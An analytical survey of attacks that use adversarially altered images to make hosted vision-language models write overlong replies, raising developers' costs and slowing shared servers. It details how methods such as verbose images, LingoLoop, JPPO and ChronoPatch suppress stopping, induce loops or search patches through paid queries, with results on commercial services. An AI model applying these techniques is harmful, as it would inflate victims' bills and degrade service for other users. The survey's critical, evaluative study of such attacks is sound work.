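# Denial of Service and Cost Exhaustion Against Hosted Multimodal AI Services

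## How a hosted vision-language service answers and charges for a request

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. People use these models to caption photographs, read receipts, answer questions about charts and operate websites from screenshots. Most of them rely on a provider, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, that runs the model on its own or rented hardware and sells access. A developer (the business or person who builds an application on the model) usually pays by the token, the unit of text or image data that the model processes.

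Denial of service is an attempt to make a computer service slow or unavailable for the people who rely on it. Cost exhaustion is an attempt to increase someone's bill while the service keeps working. Hosted models are open to both because the work needed to produce a reply depends on its length, which the input influences. *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced verbose images, which are pictures altered, often invisibly, so that a model writes a much longer reply than it would for the original. Whether such images are a practical attack or mainly a laboratory result depends largely on how providers serve and bill requests. Captioning a single photo involves most of the relevant steps.

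### From photo to caption

Suppose a travel application captions photos that its users upload. The developer's server sends each photo to the provider with a short instruction. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers who send images to the company's Claude models, has a sample request of this kind, with one image, the words "Describe this image." and an output cap of 1,024 tokens. The developer sets this cap, which is the maximum number of tokens in the reply, below the provider's own limit for the model.

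The image first becomes tokens. Claude models divide it into blocks of 28 by 28 pixels and count each block as one token, so an image costs

⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉ tokens,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A photo of 1000×1000 pixels gives 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. Bigger photos cost more, up to a ceiling: the newer Claude models shrink any image that would exceed 4,784 tokens. Other providers count differently. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* divides an image of 1024×1024 pixels into 32 × 32 patches and applies a multiplier of 1.2, which comes to 1,229 tokens. Both schemes work from the dimensions of the image and the developer's choice of model and settings, and what the picture shows makes no difference. An attacker who alters the pixels of a photo without resizing it therefore leaves the input charge exactly where it was. Any extra cost has to come from the reply.

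The model then answers in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole input, image and instruction together. In decoding, it writes the reply one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. Decoding ends when the model produces its end-of-sequence token, a special token that closes the reply, or when the reply reaches the output cap (Ni, Peng and colleagues, 2026, *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization*).

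A label in the response shows the developer whether the model ended the reply itself or the output cap cut it off. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* includes a sample response with the first label and a count of 100 input tokens and 50 output tokens. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains the second label. A sudden rise in cut-off replies from a captioning application is worth investigating, although a cap set too low also produces them without an attack.

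### Why a longer reply takes longer

Each output token needs its own pass through the model, so a caption of 1,000 tokens takes ten times as many passes as one of 100. Gao and colleagues found that response time and estimated energy use in vision-language models both rise approximately linearly with reply length.

The passes would be far slower if the model had to work through the photo and all the earlier text again each time. Instead the server stores, for every earlier token, two sets of numbers (keys and values) that each layer of the model has computed. This store is the KV cache, and it sits in the memory of the accelerator, the specialised chip that runs the model. Its size per token is

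2 × layers × key-value heads per layer × numbers per head × bytes per number,

where a head is one of several parallel units with which a layer relates tokens to one another. Take a model with 36 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number. It needs 147,456 bytes for each token, or about 191 megabytes for the 1,296 tokens of the photo, and a reply that reaches the cap of 1,024 tokens adds another 151 megabytes.

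Every decoding step must read this whole store. For that reason, *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes decoding as memory-bound, meaning that the speed of reading data from memory limits it more than the speed of arithmetic does. Late tokens in a long reply therefore take somewhat longer to generate than early ones.

Memory reads are also why providers put many customers on the same accelerators. Besides the KV cache, each step must read the model's weights, the many gigabytes of learned numbers that define it, whether it advances one customer's reply or thirty. An accelerator serving a single customer would spend most of its time rereading the same weights for each token. Providers therefore advance many replies together, now usually with continuous batching, which admits a new request as soon as a running one finishes. This saves a great deal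 of money, but it also means that one customer's long reply takes up memory on the same accelerators that serve other customers.

Users feel two separate delays. Time to first token is how long a user waits before the reply begins, which covers any queueing as well as prefill. Time per output token is the average time between tokens once the reply has begun. A reply of N tokens takes roughly

time to first token + (N − 1) × time per output token.

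The industry benchmark MLPerf Inference v6.0 limits response delays in its server tests of GPT-OSS-120B, a text-only model, according to the software company Red Hat. The P99 time to first token must stay under 3 seconds and the P99 time per output token under 80 milliseconds, where P99 is the delay that 99% of requests do not exceed. A caption generated at exactly those limits would take about 11 seconds for 100 tokens and about 85 seconds for 1,024, though it would start after 3 seconds in both cases.

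### What the caption costs

The usual price formula has two terms:

cost = (input price × input tokens) + (output price × output tokens).

OpenAI's pricing in a rate card for enterprise customers includes a third term for cached input, which is input the company has already processed and stored. It charges a lower rate for this input. The term does not apply to a photo that nobody has sent before.

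According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens in November 2026. Let the normal caption run to 100 tokens, and ignore the handful of tokens in the instruction. The request then costs

($4 × 1,296 + $20 × 100) / 1,000,000 = $0.0072,

or about seven tenths of a cent, and the photo accounts for most of it. If something makes the reply run all the way to the cap, the cost becomes

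($4 × 1,296 + $20 × 1,024) / 1,000,000 = $0.0257.

The reply is ten times as long, but the bill is only 3.6 times as large, since the charge for the photo has not moved. The same ratio holds for Anthropic's other current models, because each charges five times as much for output as for input. The amounts themselves differ enormously:

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | 1,000 requests, 100-token captions | 1,000 requests, replies at the 1,024-token cap |
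|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.18 | $0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $3.59 | $12.83 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $7.18 | $25.66 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $14.37 | $51.33 |

A developer who captions photos with Fable when Haiku would be good enough pays 80 times as much per request, far more than any attack could add under this cap.

A high cap on output length can make a single request much more expensive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that accepts images, charges $50 per million output tokens and can write up to 128,000 of them in one reply. A reply of that length would cost $6.40, against half a cent for a caption of 100 tokens. Captions don't need that much room, but an application that also writes documents or code may have good reason to allow long replies. Many current models also write intermediate reasoning before the visible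 answer, and OpenAI notes that a higher reasoning effort can raise token use and total cost while the price per token stays the same. The bill can therefore grow even when the caption the user sees looks ordinary.

Researchers usually state the strength of an attack as an amplification factor, which is the length, time or energy of the attacked request divided by that of the matching normal request. In their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ask that the two requests match in model, settings, hardware and load. For an altered photo, the natural comparison is the original. The factor depends on which quantity is compared. In the captioning example, the same pair of replies gives a factor of 10.2 for length, nearly 8 for time at the benchmark's limits and 3.6 for the bill.

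The length factor depends just as much on the baseline. If the normal caption had been 512 tokens long, the same attacked reply would have given a factor of 2. Gu and colleagues warn that a large ratio may reflect a tiny baseline more than a large operational effect. Such ratios are easy to get from captioning models that normally write a dozen words.

### Many requests or a few expensive ones

Attackers have traditionally taken down online services by sending so many requests, or such large ones, that network connections or servers run out of capacity. Operators respond with rate limits, traffic filters and spare capacity. Gu and colleagues contrast this with attacks that rely on how much computing each request requires. An image of ordinary size, sent at an ordinary rate, passes the filters that would stop a flood but makes the model do an unusual amount of computing. They compare it to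 an older attack on web servers, in which a short, carefully chosen string makes a text-matching routine perform an enormous search.

The comparison holds for the mechanism, but the sums are smaller. Suppose an attacker wants to add $1,000 to the bill of the travel application, which uses Opus 5.5 with the cap of 1,024. This would take about 139,000 requests with ordinary photos and captions, or about 39,000 with altered photos that drove every reply to the cap. That substantial reduction might keep the attacker under a rate limit, but 39,000 uploads is still a flood by most standards. An attacker can use costly requests instead of a large number of requests only where a single reply can grow very long, so the difference between the two kinds of attack depends largely on the output cap.

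An accounting of the attack should also include the effort of preparing the images. Gu and colleagues separate the one-time cost of developing an attack from the cost of each delivery, and they want failed attempts counted too. Most of the studies they reviewed report only the effects on the victim.

### The parties and three routes of attack

The captioning request involves four parties. The attacker wants to cause expense or delay. The developer holds the account and receives the invoice, the provider owns or rents the accelerators, and other users have requests waiting or running on the same machines. Who bears the loss depends partly on the billing plan and partly on how the attacker reaches the model.

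An attacker who opens an account with the provider controls everything an ordinary customer can, including the choice of model, the instruction and the output cap, but also pays for the tokens. Ni and colleagues concede that on fully metered services their attack may mainly raise the attacker's own expense, so harm to anyone else has to come through shared hardware or through a plan that does not charge for the full use. An attacker with an account also has little need for an altered image, because a request in plain words for a very long answer will often work. Wang and colleagues used plain-text prompts for the long replies in their own attack.

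The second route is through a developer's public application. The attacker uploads a photo like any other visitor, and the developer is billed for the tokens. The developer has usually fixed the model, the cap and the hidden instructions. If the application has a text box, the attacker can still ask for a long answer in writing or combine text with an altered image, the case Ni and colleagues study. If it accepts only photos, the attacker has to rely on altering the pixels, and this is where verbose images make the most sense.

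In the third route, the attacker plants an image on a web page, in a product listing or in an email, and waits for someone else's application to send it to the model. This is technically possible because Anthropic lets developers submit an image as a link to a file hosted online, and treats a computer-operating agent's screenshots as image input. The attacker needs no account and pays almost nothing per reading, but cannot control which model is used, what it is asked or how often the image is read.

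Each reading also adds less to the bill, because the application would have paid for a normal reply anyway. The extra output costs about 1.8 cents in the Opus example, so adding $1,000 would take some 54,000 readings. Gu and colleagues list retrieved content as an established channel for this family of attacks, with the attacker controlling documents, retrieval collections and tool descriptions. But they classify the verbose-image work under requests sent directly to a model.

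## How altered images lengthen a model's reply

Before writing each token, a vision-language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, including the end-of-sequence token, which ends the reply. That token is fairly likely after "a dog runs on a beach" but very unlikely after "a dog runs on a". The image is an input to this calculation at every step, so any change to its pixels shifts all the probabilities a little, including the probability of stopping.

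Most changes to an image don't lengthen the model's reply. When Gao and colleagues added random noise to photos, the captioning model BLIP-2 wrote nine or ten tokens, about as many as before. An attacker who has a copy of the model can instead calculate changes that make it less likely to stop writing. The method comes from training, where it shows whether to raise or lower each of the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce its error. The attacker applies it to the image's pixel values, changes them all slightly, recalculates, and repeats this hundreds of times. This is a white-box attack, meaning that it uses the target model's internals, which a black-box attack does not. To keep the picture looking normal, most of the studies limited the change in each colour value to at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

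Lowering the probability of the end-of-sequence token has a limited effect, because a model that still writes its usual caption and closes it with a full stop has little left to add and tends to end the reply anyway. The attack therefore also has to move the model away from that caption. It can do this by making each next word less predictable, so that the text wanders, or by pushing the model into repetition. Once a reply contains the same sentence several times, the model gives a high probability to writing it again, so the repetition has no natural stopping point.

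### The first verbose images

An earlier attack, NICGSlowDown (2022), suppressed the end-of-sequence token in smaller captioning networks. Gao and colleagues kept that aim and added two more to make the text more varied: spreading the probability more evenly over the candidate tokens, and making the model's internal states vary more from one token to the next. On BLIP-2, suppressing the end-of-sequence token alone produced captions averaging 119 tokens, and all three aims together produced captions averaging 227.

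Much of the extra text was made up. For the related model BLIP, the share of sentences that mentioned an object absent from the photo rose from 13% to 84%. Raising the limit on how much each colour value could change from 2 to 32 lengthened BLIP-2's replies from 92 tokens to 287, but it also made the alteration easier to see.

The main test used 1,000 photos from each of two public collections, MS-COCO (everyday scenes) and ImageNet (pictures sorted by the object they show), with output capped at 512 tokens. Across four models, the altered images made replies 7.87 times as long on MS-COCO and 8.56 times as long on ImageNet. Those two figures became the usual summary of the work, but the effect varied widely between models. On MS-COCO, the average reply grew from 10 tokens to 319 on BLIP (a factor of about 32), from 9 to 227 on BLIP-2 (about 26), from 45 to 321 on MiniGPT-4 (about 7) and from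 64 to 140 on InstructBLIP (about 2), all well short of the cap. The published 7.87 is the average attacked length across all four models divided by the average normal length. Averaging the four factors instead would have given nearly 17.

### Loops, imitated prompts and video

Later attacks mostly try to reach the output cap, and repetition is the most direct way to do it. *Resource Consumption Red-Teaming for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a method called RECITE, in which the attacker repeats the opening of an answer many times to form a target text, then adjusts the image's pixels until the model starts to produce that text. The number of repetitions in the target controls the intensity of the attack. Unlike with verbose images, the attacker chooses the loop in advance instead of waiting for the text to drift.

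Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LingoLoop Attack*, used 10,000 photos to measure how likely a model was to stop after each kind of word. They found that replies ended far more often after punctuation than after adjectives or adverbs. Their attack therefore concentrates on suppressing the end-of-sequence token where the model is most likely to stop. It also shrinks the model's internal states as the model writes, because they had noticed that looping replies went with smaller and less varied states.

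Fu and colleagues raised the average MS-COCO reply of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, from 67 tokens to 1,020, a factor of 15.3, with a cap of 1,024 tokens. Verbose images reached 395 tokens on the same photos. Fu and colleagues' attack fell well short of the cap on larger models, averaging 798 tokens on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 554 on InternVL3-8B, so the paper's claim that it consistently drives models to their limits is too strong.

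Testing the method's parts separately on 100 of the photos also suggests that the grammatical idea matters less than its prominence in the paper implies. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Gao and colleagues' verbose images produced 328 tokens. Suppressing the end-of-sequence token equally at every position produced 844, and weighting the suppression by part of speech raised this to 927. Most of the improvement on this model plausibly came from dropping the verbose-image method's reward for variety, which discourages the model from falling into a loop.

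*An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step attack called Verbose-Text Induction. The attacker first trains a separate language model to find a text that produces very long replies when it takes the place of the image's tokens. The attacker then alters a photo until its tokens resemble those of that text. The first step uses the reply's actual length to guide the search, whereas the earlier attacks target the probability of stopping, which doesn't guarantee a longer reply. The second step needs only the part of the model that processes images, so it takes less compute.

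Luo and colleagues altered 100 MS-COCO photos and again capped replies at 1,024 tokens. Replies reached the cap every time on three models and 99 times out of 100 on the fourth. They were 121.9 times as long as normal for BLIP-2, 87.2 times for InstructBLIP, 9.4 times for LLaVA-1.5 and 6.5 times for Qwen2-VL. Luo and colleagues describe the attacker as having only partial access, because the method does not need the parameters of the language model inside the target. But the search still has to insert text in place of image tokens, and an ordinary hosted service offers no way to do that.

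Both studies used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. Greedy decoding makes experiments repeatable, but a model is also more likely to enter a loop with it than with the random sampling that hosted services commonly use.

*VidDoS* (2026) argues that attacks designed for single images work poorly on video, because video models combine information across frames and tend to filter out a disturbance that appears in only one. Systems that react to live video, such as self-driving cars, also leave the attacker no time to compute a new alteration for each clip. The paper proposes a single universal alteration, prepared in advance, that works on any video. This would save computation as well as time, since every attack described so far needs a separate computation for each photo.

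### Later models and tighter constraints

Verbose images still work on newer open models, though the effect is smaller than on BLIP. In September 2026, Ni and colleagues tested them on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the original limit on pixel changes, a cap of 512 tokens and random sampling. The average reply to an MS-COCO image rose from 80 words to 252, and the time per request rose from 4.6 to 10.9 seconds.

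Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization (JPPO) alters the image and the visible written prompt together. It lengthened the model's reply to 441 words and 24 seconds. The attacker repeatedly submits the pair, picks phrases from the model's reply that add new words, and works them into the prompt, which may grow to 200 words. The method keeps whichever pair used the most energy.

The added text accounts for a good part of the effect. On Qwen2.5-VL, the altered image alone multiplied estimated energy by 3.9, the written prompt alone by 3.4, and the two together by 5.8. On BLIP-2, the prompt clearly had a larger effect than the image. To check that prompt length alone does not explain this, Ni and colleagues tested a neutral 200-word prompt, which no more than doubled the energy on any model. But that prompt asked for a plain, reserved description, so the comparison does not show how much JPPO gains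 over simply asking for an extremely long answer.

JPPO does not clearly beat the best attacks that leave the prompt alone. Under greedy decoding and the same 512-token cap, LingoLoop took Qwen2.5-VL from 82 tokens to 502, and JPPO took it to 511. On InstructBLIP, LingoLoop reached 495 tokens and JPPO reached 393. JPPO does stand out in how its replies look. A detector for repeated passages found none in its Qwen2.5-VL outputs, and a judging model rated its replies on average as less useful than normal ones but more useful than those from verbose images. Someone reading an application's logs would therefore have a harder time noticing them.

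*ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack under much tighter limits. The attacker may alter only 5% of the image's area, cannot change the prompt, and sees only the finished reply. The search starts with a collection of random patches, keeps those that led to the longest replies, and mixes and mutates them over many generations. A second stage makes the resulting patches fainter while checking that the reply stays long.

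Verbose images did poorly when Xing and colleagues confined the changes to a twentieth of the picture. On MS-COCO, they lengthened replies by 4% on BLIP-Large, 58% on LLaVA-1.5, 60% on InternVL3-8B and 84% on Qwen3-VL-8B. These results do not contradict the original ones, because Gao and colleagues allowed small changes to every pixel. In a fairly direct comparison on LLaVA-1.5, Luo and colleagues altered the whole image and got 519 tokens, almost five times the normal length, while the small patches produced 202.

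The constraint is only part of the explanation, however. Verbose images lengthened InternVL3-8B's replies to 362 tokens when Fu and colleagues altered the whole image, and to 389 tokens when Xing and colleagues altered only 5% of it. The ratio to the normal reply length still fell from 4.7 to 1.6, because normal replies were 76 tokens in Fu's tests and about 244 in Xing's.

ChronoPatch did better than verbose images on three of the four models, even though it had no access to the models' internals. InternVL3's replies reached 1,022 tokens, just under its cap of 1,024, and Qwen3-VL's reached 938. Much of this text was repetition. In InternVL3's replies, the share of four-token sequences that repeated an earlier one rose from 8% to 66%. BLIP-Large's replies grew only from a little over 20 tokens to 30. Within the Qwen3-VL family, replies grew by 183% for the version with 2 billion parameters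 and by 110% for the version with 32 billion, so larger models seem somewhat more resistant.

### How the cap sets the headline factor

An attack that keeps the model writing until the developer's limit cuts it off has a factor of

output cap / normal reply length.

A completely successful attack makes the model generate tokens until it reaches the output cap, so the attack's score is the cap divided by the length of the normal reply. For a photo whose normal caption is 80 tokens, a cap of 512 tokens gives a score of 512 / 80 = 6.4. With a cap of 8,192, the same attack scores about 102, provided that the model keeps generating until it reaches the cap. A higher score in one paper therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its method is better.

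Fu and colleagues provide the clearest demonstration that the lengthening factor depends on the cap on reply length, though they don't present it as one. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where normal replies averaged 68 tokens, their attack produced replies that reached caps of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, or 3.8, 7.6, 15 and 30 times the normal length. They then tested the images made for the 2,048-token cap, unchanged, with caps of roughly 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. The factors on MS-COCO were 107, 194 and 352. The paper's abstract cites the highest factor on ImageNet, 367.

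The experiment does show that a loop can persist for a very long time. At the highest cap, the replies still averaged 23,845 tokens, around three quarters of the maximum, compared with 4,668 for verbose images. This is the more worrying finding for an application that allows long outputs, and the average length conveys it better than the factor does.

Normal replies vary even more between studies than caps do. The table below gives average MS-COCO results in tokens.

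| Study | Attack and model | Cap | Normal reply | Attacked reply | Share of cap | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Verbose images, InstructBLIP | 512 | 64 | 140 | 27% | 2.2 |
| Gao and colleagues | Verbose images, BLIP-2 | 512 | 9 | 227 | 44% | 26 |
| Ni and colleagues | JPPO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B (greedy) | 512 | 82 | 511 | 100% | 6.2 |
| Fu and colleagues | LingoLoop, InstructBLIP | 1,024 | 86 | 1,002 | 98% | 11.6 |
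| Luo and colleagues | Verbose-Text Induction, InstructBLIP | 1,024 | 12 | 1,014 | 99% | 87 |
| Luo and colleagues | Verbose-Text Induction, Qwen2-VL | 1,024 | 158 | 1,024 | 100% | 6.5 |
| Xing and colleagues | ChronoPatch, InternVL3-8B | 1,024 | 244 | 1,022 | 100% | 4.2 |

In the two InstructBLIP rows with a cap of 1,024, the model is the same and the attacked replies differ by only 12 tokens, yet one attack scores 11.6 and the other 87. Fu and colleagues asked "What is the content of this image?" and got a normal answer of 86 tokens, while Luo and colleagues asked the model to describe the picture and got one of 12 tokens. The difference in wording probably explains most of the gap between the two scores.

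This also makes it harder to tell whether newer models are more resistant. BLIP-2 normally writes eight or nine tokens about a photo, while Qwen3-VL wrote about 400 in the tests by Xing and colleagues. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, no attack on Qwen3-VL there could lengthen its replies by more than a factor of about 2.5, so ChronoPatch's 2.3 is close to the maximum. A factor near 2 can therefore mean that an attack almost completely succeeded, or that it mostly failed, as verbose images did on InstructBLIP in the original study, where three quarters of the cap went unused.

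For a developer who pays by the token, the number of extra tokens is more useful than the factor by which a reply grows. Verbose-Text Induction added 1,016 tokens to a BLIP-2 caption and 866 to a Qwen2-VL caption. At the output price of Opus 5.5, those tokens would cost 2.0 cents and 1.7 cents. The captions grew by factors of 122 and 6.5, which would suggest that the BLIP-2 case was nearly twenty times worse.

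### When the question or the model changes

The results so far come from conditions that favour the attacker. Except in ChronoPatch, the attacker had access to at least part of the model's internals, and in nearly every test the model was asked the question for which the attacker had prepared the image. An attacker who plants an image doesn't control the model or the question.

Changing the question weakens the attack but does not stop it. Fu and colleagues prepared images for the question "What is shown in this image?", and the replies normally reached the 2,048-token cap. When they used other requests for a description, the replies fell to between 550 and 611 tokens, still four to eight times the normal length. Requests in Chinese, French and Japanese gave similar results. They also tried questions unrelated to the picture, such as which ocean is the largest on Earth. Qwen2.5-VL-3B normally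 answered that question in 18 tokens. With an altered image attached, it correctly named the Pacific but then kept writing, for 158 tokens on average. Verbose images had almost no effect on this question.

The attack is harder when the target is not the model used to build the image. An input that is built on one model and works against another is said to transfer. LingoLoop images built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised the replies of its larger relative, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, from 195 tokens to 357, a factor of 1.8. Random noise of the same strength raised them to 231 tokens, so not all of the increase is due to the attack. Images built on InternVL3-8B, from a different family, lengthened replies by a factor of 1.5.

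Ni and colleagues found stronger transfer. They tried JPPO inputs from each of their five open models on the other four, using both photo collections, and every combination was slower than normal, by factors from 1.8 to 13.4. On average, about half of the slowdown carried over to the other model. But these tests transferred the written prompt along with the image, and a text that encourages a long answer from one model will often do so with another, so the result is weaker evidence about a photo sent on its own.

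ChronoPatch does not need transfer, because the attacker runs the search on the target itself and uses only the length of its replies. Any hosted service that returns text reveals that length, although the search takes many paid requests. Xing and colleagues later tried it against three commercial models.

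## Tests of altered images on commercial services

Companies that sell access to closed models do not disclose the models' internals, so an attacker cannot use them to calculate pixel changes as the white-box studies did. The attacker can instead prepare an image on an open model and hope that it transfers, or submit many candidates to the service and keep whichever draws the longest replies. Fu and colleagues, who developed LingoLoop, chose transfer because they judged repeated querying too expensive and too easy for a provider to detect. Xing and colleagues chose querying for ChronoPatch and limited it to 500 requests per service.

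Together with a transfer test of JPPO, these are the main results on hosted models:

| Attack | Hosted model | Sample | Compared with | Change in reply length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingoLoop | GPT-4o | 50 images | Verbose images | +22.7% (average) |
| LingoLoop | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 images | Verbose images | +30.6% (average) |
| JPPO | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 500 image-prompt pairs | Normal requests | +7% (median) |
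| JPPO | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 500 image-prompt pairs | Normal requests | +12% (median) |
| ChronoPatch | ChatGPT-5 | Not stated | Original images | +81.5% |
| ChronoPatch | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Not stated | Original images | +42.4% |
| ChronoPatch | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not stated | Original images | +37.6% |

The largest increase is less than a doubling, while the same attacks often multiplied reply length several times on open models.

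### Images prepared on open models

Fu and colleagues altered 50 MS-COCO photos using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, sent them to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and counted the words in each reply. The reported gains in reply length, 22.7% and 30.6%, are relative to a rival attack. The paper shows reply lengths for the original photos only in a chart and does not state the increase over them.

The size of the increase depends on the baseline. When Fu and colleagues transferred LingoLoop images from InternVL3-8B to Qwen2.5-VL-32B, replies were 50% longer than normal but only 25% longer than replies to verbose images, which were already 21% longer than normal. If verbose images had no effect on the length of GPT-4o's replies, then LingoLoop lengthened them by only 22.7% over normal.

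Earlier studies disagree about how well verbose images transfer. Gao and colleagues prepared them on three other models and sent them to BLIP, whose captions grew from 10 tokens to between 15 and 63, depending on which model was used to prepare the images. But in *VLMInferSlow* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), transferred verbose images shortened BLIP's captions by 7% on MS-COCO. Across that study's four target models, the average change ranged from a 7% decrease to an 8% increase. The two studies used different sets of models, which may explain the disagreement. Transfer evidently depends heavily on the pair of models, so a result on one hosted service doesn't reliably predict the result on another.

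The JPPO test is larger and easier to interpret. On 29 June 2026, Ni and colleagues sent 500 pairs of normal and attacked requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and another 500 to Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that Alibaba hosts. They submitted each pair three times, averaged the results, and used the providers' default generation settings. In the median case, the attacked reply was 1.07 times the normal length on Gemini and 1.12 times on Qwen. It was more than 1.2 times the normal length in 94 of the 500 Gemini cases (18.8%) and 121 of the 500 Qwen cases (24.2%).

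Some of those 215 cases are probably due to chance. Gemini's default setting samples words at random, so even identical requests produce replies of different lengths, and averaging three replies removes only part of the variation. The medians are more reliable but low for an attack that changes the instruction as well as the image. By comparison, replies averaged 5.15 times the normal length when Ni and colleagues moved JPPO inputs between their five smaller open models.

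An attack could exceed the Qwen figure, however. Qwen2.5-VL-72B is open, so an attacker with enough hardware could run the optimization on the model itself, and hosting would then offer much less protection. Fu and colleagues describe the same danger for companies that build paid products on open models.

### Searching on the service itself

To test ChronoPatch on commercial services, Xing and colleagues searched for effective patches on each one, using only its finished replies to guide the search. They sent original and altered images in random order with the same prompt and settings, and measured reply lengths using the providers' token counts.

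The paper does not give the number of images or the normal reply lengths, and the size of the search is unclear. It limits the total to 500 queries "per API", which most naturally means 500 for all the images sent to one service, but elsewhere the same symbol stands for the queries used on a single image. If the limit covers all the images, the sample must have been very small. On Qwen3-VL, finding one patch that drove the reply to the cap took an average of 312 queries for the 2-billion-parameter version and 1,093 for the 32-billion-parameter version. Five hundred queries might therefore cover one or two images properly, or a handful with shorter searches.

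Such a small budget could also understate what a patient attacker would achieve. With 500 queries per image, the search reached the cap for 92% of images on the smallest Qwen3-VL model but only 36% on the largest, and more queries would presumably have raised the second figure. The budget also allows few rounds of making the patches fainter, because each round tests 128 variations by default.

Longer replies do not fully explain the reported delays. Requests with altered images took 2.25 times as long on ChatGPT-5, 1.82 times on Gemini and 2.29 times on Claude. If each token takes about the same time to generate, a reply that is 38% longer should take at most 38% longer to arrive, but the time on Claude more than doubled. On the open Qwen3-VL-8B, length and time rose by similar amounts, 133% and 142%. Part of the delay on the commercial services must have come from something else, such as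 changing server load or work that the token counts left out, so the reply lengths are better evidence of the images' effect than the delays are.

VLMInferSlow also searches on the target, but it needs more information from the service. Wang and colleagues assume that the service returns the text of the reply and the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens at each step. The attacker sends slightly different noisy versions of a photo, scores the replies, and uses the scores to estimate which pixel changes would improve the score. The score combines the length of the reply, how unlikely the end-of-sequence token is, and how evenly the probabilities are spread. The verbose images attack also optimizes for the last two.

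Wang and colleagues tested four open captioning models and no commercial ones. Replies grew by an average of 82% on MS-COCO, ranging from 52% for Florence to 128% for Flamingo. On Flamingo, the attack still lengthened replies by 64% when it used only reply length, without probabilities, so withholding probabilities would roughly halve the effect. The attack submits at least two versions of an image in each of 500 rounds, or at least 1,000 requests per image. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that request quotas would restrict it.

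Xing and colleagues limited VLMInferSlow to altering 5% of the image, the same limit as ChronoPatch. Under that limit, VLMInferSlow lengthened replies to MS-COCO images by 14% to 32%, even though it still had access to the models' output probabilities. ChronoPatch did better on all four models they tested.

### Why the results differ

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is the only hosted model that appears in two of the studies, with a 7% increase from JPPO and a 42.4% increase from ChronoPatch. The gap is probably because ChronoPatch searched on Gemini itself, while JPPO's inputs came from other models. A direct search can find weaknesses specific to the target and discard every candidate that fails. Even a crude version can work. On Qwen3-VL-8B, picking the best of many random patches raised the average reply from about 400 tokens to 730, compared with 938 for the full method.

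The choice of summary statistic also affects the results. Suppose an attack makes one reply in ten 10 times as long and leaves the rest unchanged. The average length factor is then 1.9, but the median is 1. Ni and colleagues report medians and the share of cases above 1.2, which describe the typical request well but don't show how long the longest replies became. Those replies might account for most of the extra cost. Xing and colleagues report one overall percentage per service, which a single very long reply could have changed considerably because there were few images.

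The studies also measure output length differently. Fu and colleagues counted the words a user sees, but a provider's token count can include hidden reasoning, which might be a large part of the output of a model such as ChatGPT-5. If an altered photo made the model reason for longer before giving an ordinary caption, a word count would miss the effect. Conversely, a longer caption would raise the word count but barely change the token count for a model that had already written a long chain of reasoning.

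The effect on hosted models may still be real despite these differences, since three research groups using quite different methods each found longer replies on at least one commercial service. But the best-documented test found a typical increase of only about 10%, and the larger figures come from samples of 50 or of unknown size. No test covers GPT-6 Astra, the current Claude models from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2, or any Google model newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Newer models may well respond differently, particularly if they spend more of their output on reasoning.

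### What an attack image costs to make

Building an altered image takes far more computing than answering a single request with it. The attacker therefore has to use the image many times before the victim's extra cost exceeds the cost of building it:

break-even uses = building cost / (cost of an attacked request − cost of a normal request).

Ni and colleagues measured the energy needed to build and serve these images on a single graphics card. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, building one verbose image took 4,814 seconds (about 80 minutes) and an estimated 184 kilojoules. Serving a request with that image took 2,832 joules, compared with 929 for a normal request. Each use therefore added about 1.9 kilojoules, so the added energy matches the energy spent building the image after roughly 97 uses. A JPPO image took 147 kilojoules to build and added 4.2 kilojoules per use, so it breaks even after about 35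 uses.

The same calculation is possible for all five of their models, and for the card's time as well as its energy:

| Model | Verbose images: energy | Verbose images: time | JPPO: energy | JPPO: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 29 uses | 27 uses | 22 uses | 30 uses |
| InstructBLIP | 247 | 209 | 70 | 107 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 164 | 167 | 91 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97 | 792 | 35 | 186 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 375 | 1,618 | 120 | 360 |

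Energy and time give similar break-even points for the three older models but very different ones for Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, because of the energy estimates. Dividing energy by time gives an average of 38 watts while the graphics card was building a verbose image on Qwen2.5-VL and 266 watts while serving the result. Calculating pixel changes normally keeps a graphics card busy, so the estimate for building looks too low. At 266 watts throughout, the break-even point would be about 670 uses instead of 97, so the time columns are probably more reliable.

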